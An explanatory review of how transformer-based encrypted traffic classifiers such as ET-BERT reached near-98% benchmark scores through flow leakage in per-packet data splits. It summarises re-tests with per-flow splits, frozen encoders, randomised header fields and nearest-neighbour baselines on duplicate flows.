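# Encrypted traffic classification as a case of shortcut learning and benchmark overclaiming

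## What encrypted traffic classifiers do and what a shortcut is

Encrypted traffic classification infers which application, website or malware produced a network connection without reading its content. *SoK*, a review of the field by Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), lists network management, security, quality of service and lawful interception among its uses. Older tools searched the content of packets for known strings, a method called deep packet inspection. Encryption defeats this method, so researchers turned to machine learning. Since about 2020, several groups have adapted the kind of neural network that underlies language models, and have reported accuracies of up to 98%. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, by Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), re-tested five of these models and traced most of that success to how the original experiments prepared their data.

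### What an observer on the path still sees

When someone visits a website, the browser looks up the site's numeric address (its IP address) and opens a connection with the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which delivers bytes complete and in order. Data travels in packets, each made of headers (addresses, counters, options) and a payload (the content). Three packets open the connection. The browser sends a random starting number, the server confirms it and sends its own random starting number, and the browser confirms the server's number. From then on, every packet carries a sequence number, which gives its position in the sender's stream of bytes, and an acknowledgement number, which shows how much of the other side's data has arrived. A flow is all the packets, in both directions, that share the same two addresses, two ports (numbers that separate the programs on one machine) and protocol.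 One page visit usually opens several flows, because pages load images and scripts from other servers.

Next, the browser and server set up Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The browser sends a message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods it supports and usually names the site it wants in an unencrypted field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The server needs that name because one machine often hosts many sites. It replies with its half of a key exchange, and both sides compute the same secret keys. In the current version, TLS 1.3, nearly everything after that point is encrypted, including the certificate the server uses to prove its identity. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) calls the SNI perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. The extension it describes encrypts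 the SNI too, but became a proposed standard only in March 2026, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026). Even with the extension, the server's IP address stays visible, and so does the name lookup unless the browser encrypts it separately.

When the page itself then arrives, an observer between browser and server, such as the internet provider, cannot read it. The observer can still read the addresses, ports, sequence and acknowledgement numbers of every packet, and often a timestamp, and can measure each packet's size and time of arrival. Sizes and timing alone can reveal a good deal. The IETF (2024), the body that standardises internet protocols, acknowledges in its draft of the revised TLS 1.3 standard that traffic analysis is particularly easy when there are few possible messages to tell apart, such as the films on one video server. The IRTF, its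 research counterpart, calls such attacks on web browsing "website fingerprinting" in a draft, and notes that they also work on encrypted video streams from Netflix. A classifier can therefore succeed on encrypted traffic by using packet sizes and timing. The contested claim concerns only the encrypted bytes themselves.

### Why the encrypted bytes should reveal only their length

TLS 1.3, whose standard was revised in *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC Editor, July 2026), sends data in records and protects each one with authenticated encryption. The sender uses a secret key and a nonce (a value that never repeats under one key) to turn the plaintext into a ciphertext and a short tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. The nonce changes with every record and the key with every connection, so the same page sent twice produces two unrelated strings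 of bytes.

Without padding, TLS encryption still reveals the length of the content. With the usual ciphers, 1,000 bytes of content become a record body of 1,017 bytes: the content, one byte for its type and a 16-byte tag. This overhead is constant, so an observer can subtract it to find the content's length. Applications can add padding to obscure the length, and the IETF draft requires that an attacker be unable to tell how much of a padded record is content. But padding uses extra bandwidth, and TLS leaves the decision to the application.

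Cryptographers state the rest of the guarantee as indistinguishability. Let m₀ and m₁ be any two messages of equal length, and let D be any feasible procedure that takes a ciphertext and outputs 0 or 1. The encryption is secure if

|Pr[D(Enc(m₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(Enc(m₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε

for a negligibly small ε. A neural network is one such procedure. If a network received nothing but ciphertexts of equal length from 120 equally common websites, it should name the right site about once in 120 attempts, or 0.8% of the time. A network that did reliably better would amount to an attack on the cipher. Nobody has proved that the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most common cipher in TLS, meets this bound; confidence in it rests on more than two decades of failed attacks. That is still a lot of evidence for a traffic classifier to overturn.

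Wickramasinghe and colleagues therefore argue that a model can learn only the length of a ciphertext under TLS 1.3. They cite seven studies that instead assume ciphers are imperfectly random and leave patterns a model can find. One of these studies is the paper on ET-BERT, the main model in the later re-tests.

### How ET-BERT works

*ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) applies the two-stage training method of BERT, a language model from 2018, to encrypted traffic. In the first stage, pre-training, researchers train a network called the encoder on unlabelled data by hiding words and having it predict them from their neighbours, so the correct answers come from the data. The aim is an encoder that turns any input into a vector of numbers (an embedding) that captures the input's useful properties. In the second stage, fine-tuning, they attach a small classifier, called the head, and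 train on labelled examples of the target task.

ET-BERT treats network bytes as if they were text. It groups consecutive packets in the same direction of a flow into a "burst" and cuts the bytes into two-byte units, which gives a vocabulary of up to 65,536 "words". The encoder is a standard 12-layer transformer that takes up to 512 units and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. Lin and colleagues pre-trained it on about 30 GB of traffic with two tasks. In the first, they selected 15% of the units at random, masked most of these, and trained the encoder to restore the originals. In the second, they cut bursts in half and trained the encoder to decide whether two halves came from the same burst, which was true in half of the cases. The training objective is the sum of the two losses.

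Zhao and colleagues argue that the first exercise, guessing a hidden byte of ciphertext from its neighbours, makes little sense as training. Words in a sentence can be used to predict one another, as can patches of a photograph, but strong encryption removes any correlation between the bytes of a payload.

Before fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues deleted the Ethernet header, the IP header and the TCP ports, because a model could memorise addresses. They kept the rest of the TCP header, including the sequence and acknowledgement numbers. They then built two versions of the model, one that labels a single packet and one that labels a flow from five consecutive packets. For both, they trained every parameter of the encoder and the head on the labelled examples.

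What a good score shows depends on whether researchers freeze the encoder. If they do, only the head learns from the labels, so the result depends on what the embeddings captured during pre-training. If they don't, the encoder can learn the task from scratch. Zhao and colleagues accept unfrozen training as legitimate but point out that, with hundreds of thousands of labelled samples, it can overwrite what the encoder learned in pre-training. A high score is then evidence that the whole classifier works on that dataset, but little evidence that the pre-trained representation is good.

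Lin and colleagues had some evidence that pre-training mattered. With at most 100 training samples per class, the single-packet version scored 94.0% on one of their tasks, while the same network without pre-training scored 56.4%. But the traffic for that task came from the ISCX-VPN dataset, which was also part of the pre-training data, so the comparison does not measure how much pre-training would help on unfamiliar traffic.

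### The three benchmarks

Draper-Gil and colleagues published the ISCX-VPN dataset in 2016. It contains traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity captured from applications such as Skype, Hangouts and Gmail, partly over ordinary connections and partly through a virtual private network (VPN), which adds a further layer of encryption. Researchers have divided it into classes in different ways. Lin and colleagues used 12 classes of service in one task and 17 applications in another. Zhao and colleagues defined a two-class task (VPN or not), a six-class task (web browsing, chat, email and so on) and a task with 16 applications. Two scores reported on ISCX-VPN may therefore be for different tasks.

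USTC-TFC, which Wang and colleagues published in 2017, is the malware benchmark. Ten of its 20 classes are harmless applications, such as BitTorrent, FaceTime, Gmail and Skype, and the other ten are malware run in controlled environments. The task is either to separate malicious from harmless traffic or to name the application. Lin and colleagues themselves noticed that some of the malicious traffic contains unencrypted application data.

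CSTNET-TLS1.3 is newer and comes from the ET-BERT paper. Lin and colleagues recorded it passively on the China Science and Technology Network between March and July 2021. They chose 120 sites that used TLS 1.3 from a ranking of the 5,000 most popular and labelled each flow by its SNI. The dataset has 46,372 flows and 581,709 packets. Zhao and colleagues found that the released files omit the TCP handshake and the Client Hello, so a model trained on them cannot read the site's name from the SNI. Identifying the site, a task called TLS-120 in the re-tests, is the hardest of the common tasks and the closest to classifying fully encrypted traffic.

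### What ET-BERT scored, and how its authors explained it

Papers in this field mainly report accuracy and macro-F1. Accuracy is the share of samples that a classifier labels correctly. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes. The F1 score of a class X is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), where precision is the share of samples labeled X that are truly X, and recall is the share of true X samples that the classifier labels X.

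Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely when classes differ in size. Suppose a test set has 90 flows of video, five of chat and five of email, and a classifier answers "video" every time. Its accuracy is 90%. For video, precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.95; for chat and email, F1 is zero. Macro-F1 is the average of the three, about 32%. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, an older method called FlowPrint showed a similar gap on traffic from the anonymity network Tor, with 90.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 36.5%. Some later papers instead report micro-F1, which pools the errors of all classes before computing the score. When each sample has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, so it hides the same failures on rare classes.

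ET-BERT looked excellent by either measure. The single-packet version reached a macro-F1 of 97.4% on CSTNET-TLS1.3, ten points above PERT, an earlier pre-trained model. Lin and colleagues concluded that TLS 1.3 traffic still contains "implicit patterns" and that their model learned them from ciphertext without relying on plaintext fields. They attributed the model's success to the "imperfect randomness" of the ciphers and offered two pieces of evidence.

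One was a set of 15 statistical tests on the output of five ciphers. Each test yields a p-value. For a perfectly random source, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in twenty should fall below 0.05 by chance. The paper mistakenly treats a p-value of 1 as the mark of perfect randomness, and concludes that the ciphers fall short because their values ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99. Four of the 75 values are below 0.05, close to the 3.75 expected from five sound ciphers. None of the four comes from the version of AES most common in TLS 1.3, or from 3DES, an outdated cipher that the paper describes as weaker.

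The other piece of evidence was that ET-BERT came closest to 100% on the datasets that include older ciphers such as RC4 and 3DES. But those datasets also have the fewest classes (12 to 20, against 120 to 215 for the rest), which usually makes a task easier. On CSTNET-TLS1.3, where one modern cipher dominates, the model still scored 97.4%, which weak ciphers cannot explain.

The version of ET-BERT that labels single packets often beat the version that reads five packets at once, a result that deserved more attention than it got. The macro-F1 scores were 99.2% to 58.9% on Tor traffic and 99.4% to 73.1% on the 17 applications of ISCX-VPN. Part of the gap might come from the larger number of packets available for training, but with both versions limited to 100 samples per class on ISCX-VPN, the single-packet version still led by 20 points. It is odd for a classifier to do so much better when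 it sees less of the connection, and the cipher explanation doesn't account for it.

### Shortcuts and leakage

If the ciphertext is an unlikely source for such scores, the model must have used something else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a general account of how that happens. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but does not carry over to "more challenging testing conditions", including real use. The definition depends on a distinction between two kinds of test data. Researchers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing, so the test samples come from the same distribution as the training samples. Such a test set is called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test data differ systematically from the training data, for example because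 they were collected in another place, at another time or by another method.

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes. At least three rules fit the original data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures with the same layout could not distinguish these rules.

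Their taxonomy generalises the example by sorting decision rules according to the data they work on. Of the rules that fit the training data, some fail on an i.i.d. test set because they have overfitted. Among the rules that pass, the intended solution also works on o.o.d. data, while shortcuts fail there. Training does not favour the intended solution, since it rewards any feature that separates the classes in the training data. A larger dataset does not reliably help, because it can have the same systematic bias as a smaller one.

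Whether a rule counts as intended depends on the classifier's purpose. An operator who wants to recognise one particular server may accept a rule based on its address. The same rule is a shortcut if the claim is that the model recognises an application wherever it runs. The relevant changed conditions for a traffic classifier are therefore those it would meet in deployment, first new connections and then other servers, other networks and later months.

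Shortcuts and leakage often occur together, but they are different. A shortcut is a rule the model applies. Leakage is a fault in the test that gives the model information about the test answers during training that it would not have in use. The stars and moons example involves a shortcut without leakage, because no test picture had appeared in training and the experimenters had just placed the objects badly. Leakage can also occur without a shortcut, for example when the training data includes copies of test samples but the model is too simple to memorise them.

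Researchers can often fix leakage by splitting the same data more carefully, but when the whole dataset supports a shortcut, they need new data or must remove the feature that creates it. With network traffic, the split is the first thing to suspect. Shuffling packets at random gives the training and test sets the same distribution, but the sets are not independent if packets from the same flow end up in both.

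## How testing on packets from known connections produced 98% accuracy

When researchers split packets at random into training and test sets, most test packets come from a flow that also has packets in the training data, labelled with the right class. A classifier can then label a test packet correctly just by recognising that it belongs to the same flow as a training packet. ET-BERT's input contains no addresses or ports, but the rest of the TCP header is still enough to identify the flow.

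### How a test packet gives away its flow

Suppose a browser opens a connection with the random starting number 2,913,400,000 and the server answers with 871,200,000. Every later packet from the browser has a sequence number slightly above the first value and an acknowledgement number slightly above the second. Packets from the server have the two numbers swapped. Each number grows by one per byte sent, so a transfer of 100,000 bytes moves it through about 0.002% of its 4.3 billion possible values. The pair therefore stays within a tiny fraction of its 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and the ranges of two flows almost never overlap. Zhao and colleagues call such values implicit flow identifiers. The TCP timestamp is another, because packets from the same session have timestamps close together.

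ET-BERT's input format makes the link easy to learn. A sequence number takes up four bytes, and the model reads bytes in two-byte units. The unit that holds the upper half of the number changes only once per 65,536 bytes of data, so in a short flow it usually has the same value in every packet that travels in one direction. That value has nothing to do with the website, but if ten training packets contain it and all ten belong to site 47, the model can learn the association and apply it to an eleventh packet in the test set.

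How often does a test packet have such a companion? Suppose each packet goes to the training set with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A test packet from a flow of n packets has n − 1 flow-mates, and each of them misses the training set with probability 0.2. So

P(at least one flow-mate in training) = 1 − 0.2^(n−1)

The chance that a test packet has at least one flow-mate (another packet from the same flow) in the training set is zero for a flow of one packet, 80% for two packets, 96% for three and 99.8% for five. Lin and colleagues' published counts give an average of about 12 packets per flow in CSTNET-TLS1.3. For a flow of that length, a test packet has nearly nine flow-mates in training on average, and the chance that it has none is about one in 49 million. Long flows also contribute more test packets than short ones, which makes flow-mates in training even more common.

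A per-packet split therefore measures how well a model recognises connections from its training data. In use, each connection starts from new random numbers, so the associations the model learned in training are useless.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, tested this reasoning by varying the number of packets they kept from each flow. With one packet per flow, per-packet and per-flow splits gave almost the same accuracy. The gap grew as they added packets, reaching 17.8 points on ISCX-VPN and 4.3 points on USTC-TFC with all packets included. They also trained classifiers on single header fields. On ISCX-VPN, switching from a per-packet to a per-flow split lowered macro-F1 by 21.6 points for the classifier trained on the sequence number and by 28.4 points for the one trained on the acknowledgement number.

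But when Yu and colleagues deleted either field from the full set and retrained, the score fell by no more than 0.2 points, probably because the remaining fields still identify the flow. A researcher who checks for leakage by removing one field at a time could easily conclude that sequence numbers don't matter.

*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) reports a related result about the statistical association between header fields and class labels. Replacing absolute values, such as raw timestamps, with relative ones weakened the association, most of all in malware datasets. Relative values preserve how a flow develops but discard its arbitrary starting point, so the lost part of the association came from the starting point.

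### The re-test by Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues presented their study at SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, in September 2025. They compared six pre-trained models on six tasks. Besides ET-BERT, they tested TrafficFormer, which extends ET-BERT's pre-training to cover the order and direction of packets; YaTC and NetMamba, which arrange the bytes of several packets like the rows of an image; and netFound, which reads header information and only the first 12 bytes of each payload. The sixth, Pcap-Encoder, is their own.

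The researchers first removed packets that belong to no application, such as address requests and device discovery, which made up about 5% of ISCX-VPN and 10% of USTC-TFC. They then split the flows 7 to 1 between training and test data. The test set kept its natural class proportions, but they cut the training set until every class had as many packets as the smallest one. For TLS-120, this left 98,640 training packets (822 per site) and 553,994 test packets. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the original ET-BERT procedure, which randomly assigns 80% of packets to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.

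The table gives the accuracy on TLS-120, in per cent, when each model classifies single packets.

| Model | Per-packet split, unfrozen | Per-packet split, frozen | Per-flow split, unfrozen | Per-flow split, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 26.8 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 13.5 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 53.3 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
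| netFound | 71.0 | 10.8 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

ET-BERT's score fell from 97.4% to 28.0% with the per-flow split, which keeps each flow entirely in either the training set or the test set, and to 10.9% when Zhao and colleagues also froze the encoder. None of the five earlier models reached 44% with this split. Most frozen encoders scored poorly even with the leak (second column), so the leak produced scores near 98% only when training could update the whole network.

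On VPN-app, the task with 16 applications, the per-flow split lowered accuracy less but still lowered macro-F1 considerably. ET-BERT's accuracy dropped from 96.8% to 82.8% and its macro-F1 from 97.0% to 69.7%, which means the errors were mostly in small classes.

Frozen encoders with a per-flow split are the strictest of these tests, and Zhao and colleagues ran it on all six tasks. These are the macro-F1 scores, in per cent, with the number of classes in brackets:

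| Model | VPN or not (2) | Service (6) | VPN-app (16) | Malware or not (2) | USTC application (20) | TLS-120 (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 84.6 | 64.2 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 6.7 |
| YaTC | 83.9 | 60.1 | 44.3 | 99.5 | 78.0 | 9.6 |
| NetMamba | 74.5 | 49.0 | 28.4 | 97.5 | 57.7 | 4.5 |
| TrafficFormer | 90.9 | 69.4 | 54.4 | 100.0 | 65.0 | 24.0 |
| netFound | 61.9 | 36.5 | 15.3 | 99.4 | 30.7 | 0.5 |
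| Pcap-Encoder | 99.9 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 100.0 | 87.1 | 63.7 |

Every model scored at least 97.5% on the malware task, even though the encoder was frozen and no training packets came from the same flows as the test packets. Shared flows cannot explain that result, so either the task is very easy or the dataset contains some other cue.

The tables are limited as evidence against individual papers, because not all of the original experiments had the leak. According to the survey in the same study, ET-BERT and TrafficFormer came with per-packet splits, NetMamba and netFound already split by flow, and YaTC's procedure is unknown. NetMamba's 97.4% is therefore its accuracy when the leak is available, not a reproduction of a result its developers claimed. The tests also put YaTC, NetMamba and netFound at a disadvantage, because these models expect several packets at once. To make them classify single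 packets, Zhao and colleagues gave YaTC and NetMamba five copies of the same packet, and netFound 72.

### Removing the random numbers

The comparison of splits shows that training on other packets from the same connections raised test accuracy. To find out what in those packets helped, Zhao and colleagues kept the per-packet split and replaced the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in ET-BERT's input with random values. When they did this only in the test data, accuracy on TLS-120 fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. That drop exaggerates the effect of removing the fields' information, because the test input was also unlike anything in the training data, a problem that Yu and colleagues examine in detail. When Zhao and colleagues randomised the fields in both the training and test data and retrained the model, accuracy was 52.2%.

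The drop from 97.4% to 52.2% is the cleanest estimate in the study because the dataset, split and model all stayed the same. The 45 points depended on three kinds of header value, two of which start at a random number in every connection. The remaining 52.2% is well above the 28.0% from the per-flow split. Zhao and colleagues attribute the excess to further leakage, but part of it could also come from the larger training set in the per-packet experiment.

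They got a similar result from a random forest, an older method that averages the votes of many decision trees. The forest received only header fields, with no payload. On TLS-120 with a per-packet split, it reached 98.9% accuracy, mainly by using parts of the IP addresses. Without the addresses it still reached 92.6%, and the sequence and acknowledgement numbers became its most important features. Lin and colleagues had taken a score of 97.4% as evidence of patterns in the ciphertext, but a method with no access to the ciphertext can score close to that.

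The leak also accounts for an oddity in the original ET-BERT results, where the version that read one packet often beat the version that read five. When a sample consists of a whole flow, its packets cannot end up on both sides of the split, so the five-packet version had no flow-mates to recognise. In the re-test on TLS-120, where neither version had this help, ET-BERT reached 28.0% from one packet and 55.3% from five. (On VPN-app the single-packet version stayed ahead, so the explanation may not cover every task.)

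The most extreme case was Tor, where Lin and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 99.2% from single packets. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that the Tor benchmark they tested had 1.85 million packets but only 68 usable flows, averaging about 27,000 packets per flow. If packets are split at random, nearly every test packet therefore has thousands of packets from the same flow in the training set. When they kept each flow entirely in training or entirely in testing and masked addresses and ports, ET-BERT scored 19.3% and the best model they tested scored 25.8%.

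### How much pre-training contributed

Zhao and colleagues also replaced ET-BERT's pre-trained weights with random values and then trained it on TLS-120 with the per-packet split. It reached 97.1%, compared with 97.4% with pre-training. They conclude that the pre-training is "mostly useless". Lin and colleagues found a large benefit from pre-training with at most 100 training samples per class. The two results are compatible if pre-training helps only when labels are scarce.

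The run with random weights is limited evidence about the value of pre-training, because memorising which number belongs to which site requires no prior knowledge of network traffic. The study does not report the same run with a per-flow split. The frozen results are better evidence. With a per-flow split, a classifier trained on ET-BERT's unchanged embeddings identified the right site in 10.9% of cases, which is better than the 0.8% expected from guessing but far from useful.

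Zhao and colleagues also examined the embeddings, whose structure came almost entirely from the labelled data. For each packet, they found the five packets with the most similar vectors and counted how many came from the same website. Before any training on labels, 71% of packets had no neighbour from their own site. After full retraining, 97% of packets had all five neighbours from their own site.

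Unlike ET-BERT, their own model, Pcap-Encoder, was designed on the assumption that the payload is unreadable, so its pre-training concentrates on headers. It builds on T5, a language model that answers questions about a given text. In the first stage, the encoder learned to compress each of about 500,000 packets into a single vector from which a decoder could rebuild the packet. In the second, it learned to answer eight types of question about a packet, such as what its destination address is or whether its checksum (a value for detecting transmission errors) is correct. It answered 98.2% of test questions correctly.

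With a frozen encoder and a per-flow split, Pcap-Encoder reached a macro-F1 of 63.7% on TLS-120. When Zhao and colleagues removed the payload, the score was almost unchanged at 63.6%. It fell to 1.5% when they removed the IP and TCP headers, and to 13.0% when they removed only the IP addresses.

That last number weakens the study's claim that Pcap-Encoder is the only model with a meaningful representation. The other five models classified packets without real addresses, because their developers had deleted or scrambled them. Without real addresses, TrafficFormer scored 24.0% on TLS-120 and 54.4% on VPN-app, while Pcap-Encoder scored 13.0% and 52.5%. Most of Pcap-Encoder's lead on TLS-120 therefore came from information the others lacked. Addresses help other encoders just as much. Liu and colleagues found that leaving addresses and ports in the input raised the macro-F1 of a fully retrained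 ET-BERT on whole flows from 60.0% to 85.2%.

Simple methods did at least as well as Pcap-Encoder when given the same header fields. LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees that correct one another's errors, reached a macro-F1 of 82.4% on TLS-120 and 82.6% on VPN-app. Without addresses, it scored 40.6% and 74.5%. The best fully retrained encoders among the five earlier models scored 38.9% and 69.7% on the same per-flow splits, so the difference on TLS-120 was small. Simple methods were also faster. On VPN-app, a random forest took 22 seconds to train and 5 seconds to classify the test set. The pre-trained models took 2 to 500 times as long to train, and the slowest took about 2,000 times as long to classify the test set.

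### What the drop from 97.4% to 28.0% leaves out

The per-packet and per-flow experiments differ in their training sets as well as in how they split the data. In the per-packet experiment, ET-BERT trained on 80% of all packets in their natural proportions. In the per-flow experiment, it trained on 822 packets per site because the training set was balanced. A smaller training set lowers scores even if leakage stays the same, and a balanced one can lower them when the test set is unbalanced. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in their tests on whole flows. They repeated one test with the original, unbalanced proportions and found that ET-BERT's score increased, but they do not report by how much. The split therefore does not explain all of the 69-point drop, and the experiment with randomised header fields is better evidence of the split's effect.

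The low scores also apply only to single packets. When the models could read several packets of a flow, some did far better on TLS-120, again with a per-flow split:

| Model | Accuracy, frozen (%) | Accuracy, unfrozen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 20.5 | 55.3 |
| YaTC | 34.0 | 77.3 |
| NetMamba | 16.9 | 78.3 |
| TrafficFormer | 46.3 | 71.4 |
| netFound | 28.0 | 90.8 |

The test included only flows with at least five packets, which favours the models. Even so, netFound identified the correct site out of 120 about 90% of the time, with balanced training data and no packets from the test flows in the training set. It uses up to 72 packets, along with their sizes and the intervals between them, so it could have succeeded without any weakness in the encryption. The same model scored 28.0% with a frozen encoder, so its success is not evidence that the pre-trained representation is good. Using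 whole flows did not help on VPN-app, where no fully retrained model scored above 60.0%.

I would be wrong, then, to conclude that deep learning fails on encrypted traffic.

The leak undermines the single-packet scores, which are the main evidence that ciphertext contains readable patterns. Scores from whole flows need to be checked separately.

### When separate flows look the same

A per-flow split removes the shared random numbers, but two separate flows can still be identical in everything else a classifier sees. Pesek, Luxemburk and Hynek (2025), in *Lightweight Traffic Classification*, showed how much this matters with a method that hardly learns. They described each flow by the size, direction and waiting time of its first ten packets, which gave 30 numbers. They then gave each new flow the label of the most similar training flow, meaning the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences.

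They compared this nearest-neighbour method with the best published results on nine tasks from eight datasets. It was more accurate than the published models on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used collection of simulated attacks (99.8% against 95.8%), and on a VPN dataset called VNAT (99.9% against 98.0%). It came within 0.4 points of the published accuracy on four other tasks. It fell 2.2 points short on USTC-TFC and about 7 points short on two ISCX-VPN tasks, where the published model also read payload bytes.

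Pesek and colleagues then reduced the training data. With 10% of it left, the median loss of accuracy was below one percentage point, and with 1% left it was below three. Only the ISCX-VPN tasks showed a large drop. A method that copies the label of the nearest example can stay accurate after such cuts only if the data contain many near-copies. The method did fail on some rare classes, which the accuracy figures don't show. On CIC-IDS-2017, recall averaged over the classes was 88.0%.

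In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 12 datasets and 15 tasks. For most of the datasets, they tuned the number of packets and the relative weight of size, direction and timing. On average, the nearest-neighbour method came within 2.9 points of the best published result. On the ISCX-VPN application task, it scored about 10 points higher than a published model that also did not read payloads. It did worse on two large datasets from a real backbone network, scoring 92.3% against 97.2% on one and 72.9% against 80.9% on the other. More complex models seem to be worth using where traffic is more varied.

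To explain the high scores, Jerabek and colleagues counted flows with exactly the same sequence of packet features. In more than half of the datasets, over 50% of flows had an exact duplicate. The nearest-neighbour method also tended to score higher on datasets with more same-class duplicates, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This correlation covers only 15 tasks and doesn't show that duplicates caused the high scores, since laboratory datasets may be both repetitive and easy for other reasons. But the mechanism is plausible because clients and servers follow fixed protocols, apps send the same requests for every user, and automatic updates and bots generate repetitive traffic.

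Repeated flows are a less clear-cut fault than shared sequence numbers. A classifier cannot use one connection's random starting number to classify a new connection, but an app may well produce the same packet sizes tomorrow. Jerabek and colleagues accept that duplicates between training and test data do no harm if they would also occur in real use. Duplicates are a problem if the repetition does not last, and a random split cannot test this because it mixes flows from the same period and machines.

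They checked this on two datasets. One contains a month of backbone network traffic that uses QUIC, a newer transport protocol that often replaces TCP on the web. A random split gave 79.4% accuracy. When they trained on one week and tested on each of the next three, accuracy was 75.5%, 71.9% and 71.0%. In the first test week, Google changed the certificates of most of its services, which altered the traffic. The other dataset contains encrypted name lookups, where accuracy fell from 98.7% to 79.6% when the test set included only servers absent from training. Scores can fall even further when whole recordings are kept apart. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) reports that macro-F1 on one dataset was 0.992 under the usual protocol and 0.567 when all flows from a recording were placed in either the training set or the test set.

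Duplicates can also make a perfect score impossible. If two identical flows have different labels, no classifier that sees only those features can get both right. Jerabek and colleagues turn this into an upper limit:

maximum accuracy = (N_unique + N_same + Σ maj(Cᵢ)) / N

Here N is the number of flows, N_unique the number without a duplicate, and N_same the number of duplicates whose copies all have the same label. Each Cᵢ is a group of identical flows with conflicting labels, and maj(Cᵢ) is the number of flows in the group with its most common label. Suppose six of ten flows are unique and the other four are identical, three labelled "chat" and one "email". The best possible classifier predicts "chat" for all four and gets 90% accuracy.

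On most of the datasets the limit was between 98% and 100%, but it was 93.5% on one collection of mobile apps and 94.5% on the ISCX-VPN task of identifying the traffic type. On three security datasets, the nearest-neighbour method was within 0.15 points of the limit, so a new model could improve on it very little. The limit applies only to the packet features in the comparison, so a model that uses other data could exceed it.

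The conflicting labels are a practical problem for intrusion detection. In CIC-IDS-2017, 52% of malicious flows matched a flow labeled harmless, and in UNSW-NB15, another attack dataset, 60% did. A detector that flagged every ambiguous flow would raise a false alarm on at least 9.1% of harmless flows in CIC-IDS-2017 and 2.7% in UNSW-NB15. Jerabek and colleagues suspect errors in the labels.

### What self-supervised learning can still find

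Liu and colleagues asked whether the failure that Zhao and colleagues found came from self-supervised pre-training on unlabelled data itself or from how it was applied in earlier models. They kept all packets from a flow on the same side of the train-test split, masked addresses and ports, and reported results with both frozen and unfrozen encoders.

They began by measuring how much one byte reveals about another byte k positions later. The measure is mutual information, in bits:

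I_k = Σ P_k(x, y) log₂ [P_k(x, y) / (P_k(x) P_k(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of byte values x and y, and P_k(x, y) is the frequency with which they occur k positions apart. If the bytes are independent, the sum is zero. For ciphertext, it was close to zero at every distance measured, as the theory of encryption predicts. In the parts of TLS messages that remain readable, the dependence was much stronger, especially between adjacent bytes.

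This supports the objection to pre-training on ciphertext, but Liu and colleagues also correct a premise of the earlier re-test. Zhao and colleagues had treated the payloads in CSTNET-TLS1.3 as entirely encrypted because the released files omit the Client Hello. Liu and colleagues point out that the first remaining packet can still contain the Server Hello, the server's unencrypted reply, which includes the chosen cipher and other settings.

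They tested how much that packet matters by shuffling payload bytes in the first five packets of each flow. Their best model, AlignTraffic, was 90.4% accurate on the original data. Shuffling the payloads of the last four of these packets reduced accuracy only to 89.0%, while shuffling the first packet's payload alone reduced it to 61.1%. Replacing all payloads with random bytes gave 60.6%. Almost all the useful payload information was therefore in the first packet, and the headers and packet sizes alone were enough for about 60% accuracy.

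Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in ET-BERT's pre-training exercise that is unrelated to encryption. Its two-byte units overlap, so the bytes a, b, c, d become ab, bc and cd. If the exercise hides bc, the model can read b from ab and c from cd. This shortcut lets it solve the task by copying, without learning how bytes relate to one another. YaTC instead hides whole blocks of bytes and rewards predictions that are numerically close to the original bytes, so its reconstructions drift towards average values.

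To test this diagnosis, they built ByteBERT, which keeps ET-BERT's network and training schedule but treats each byte as a separate unit. On whole flows from CSTNET-TLS1.3, macro-F1 rose from 11.5% to 48.9% with a frozen encoder and from 60.0% to 86.2% with full retraining. The two models differ only in their units and prediction targets, so these gains are good evidence that ET-BERT's design failed to use information present in the traffic.

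AlignTraffic combines ByteBERT with a second encoder that learns how to group bytes. During pre-training, it learns to match the two encoders' vectors for the same traffic sample and to tell them apart from those of other samples. The macro-F1 scores on whole flows from CSTNET-TLS1.3 were as follows:

| Method | Frozen (%) | Unfrozen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 11.5 | 60.0 |
| YaTC | 35.8 | 74.4 |
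| NetMamba | 11.8 | 77.1 |
| ByteBERT | 48.9 | 86.2 |
| AlignTraffic | 64.2 | 89.2 |
| Decision trees on header and TLS fields | – | 58.5 |

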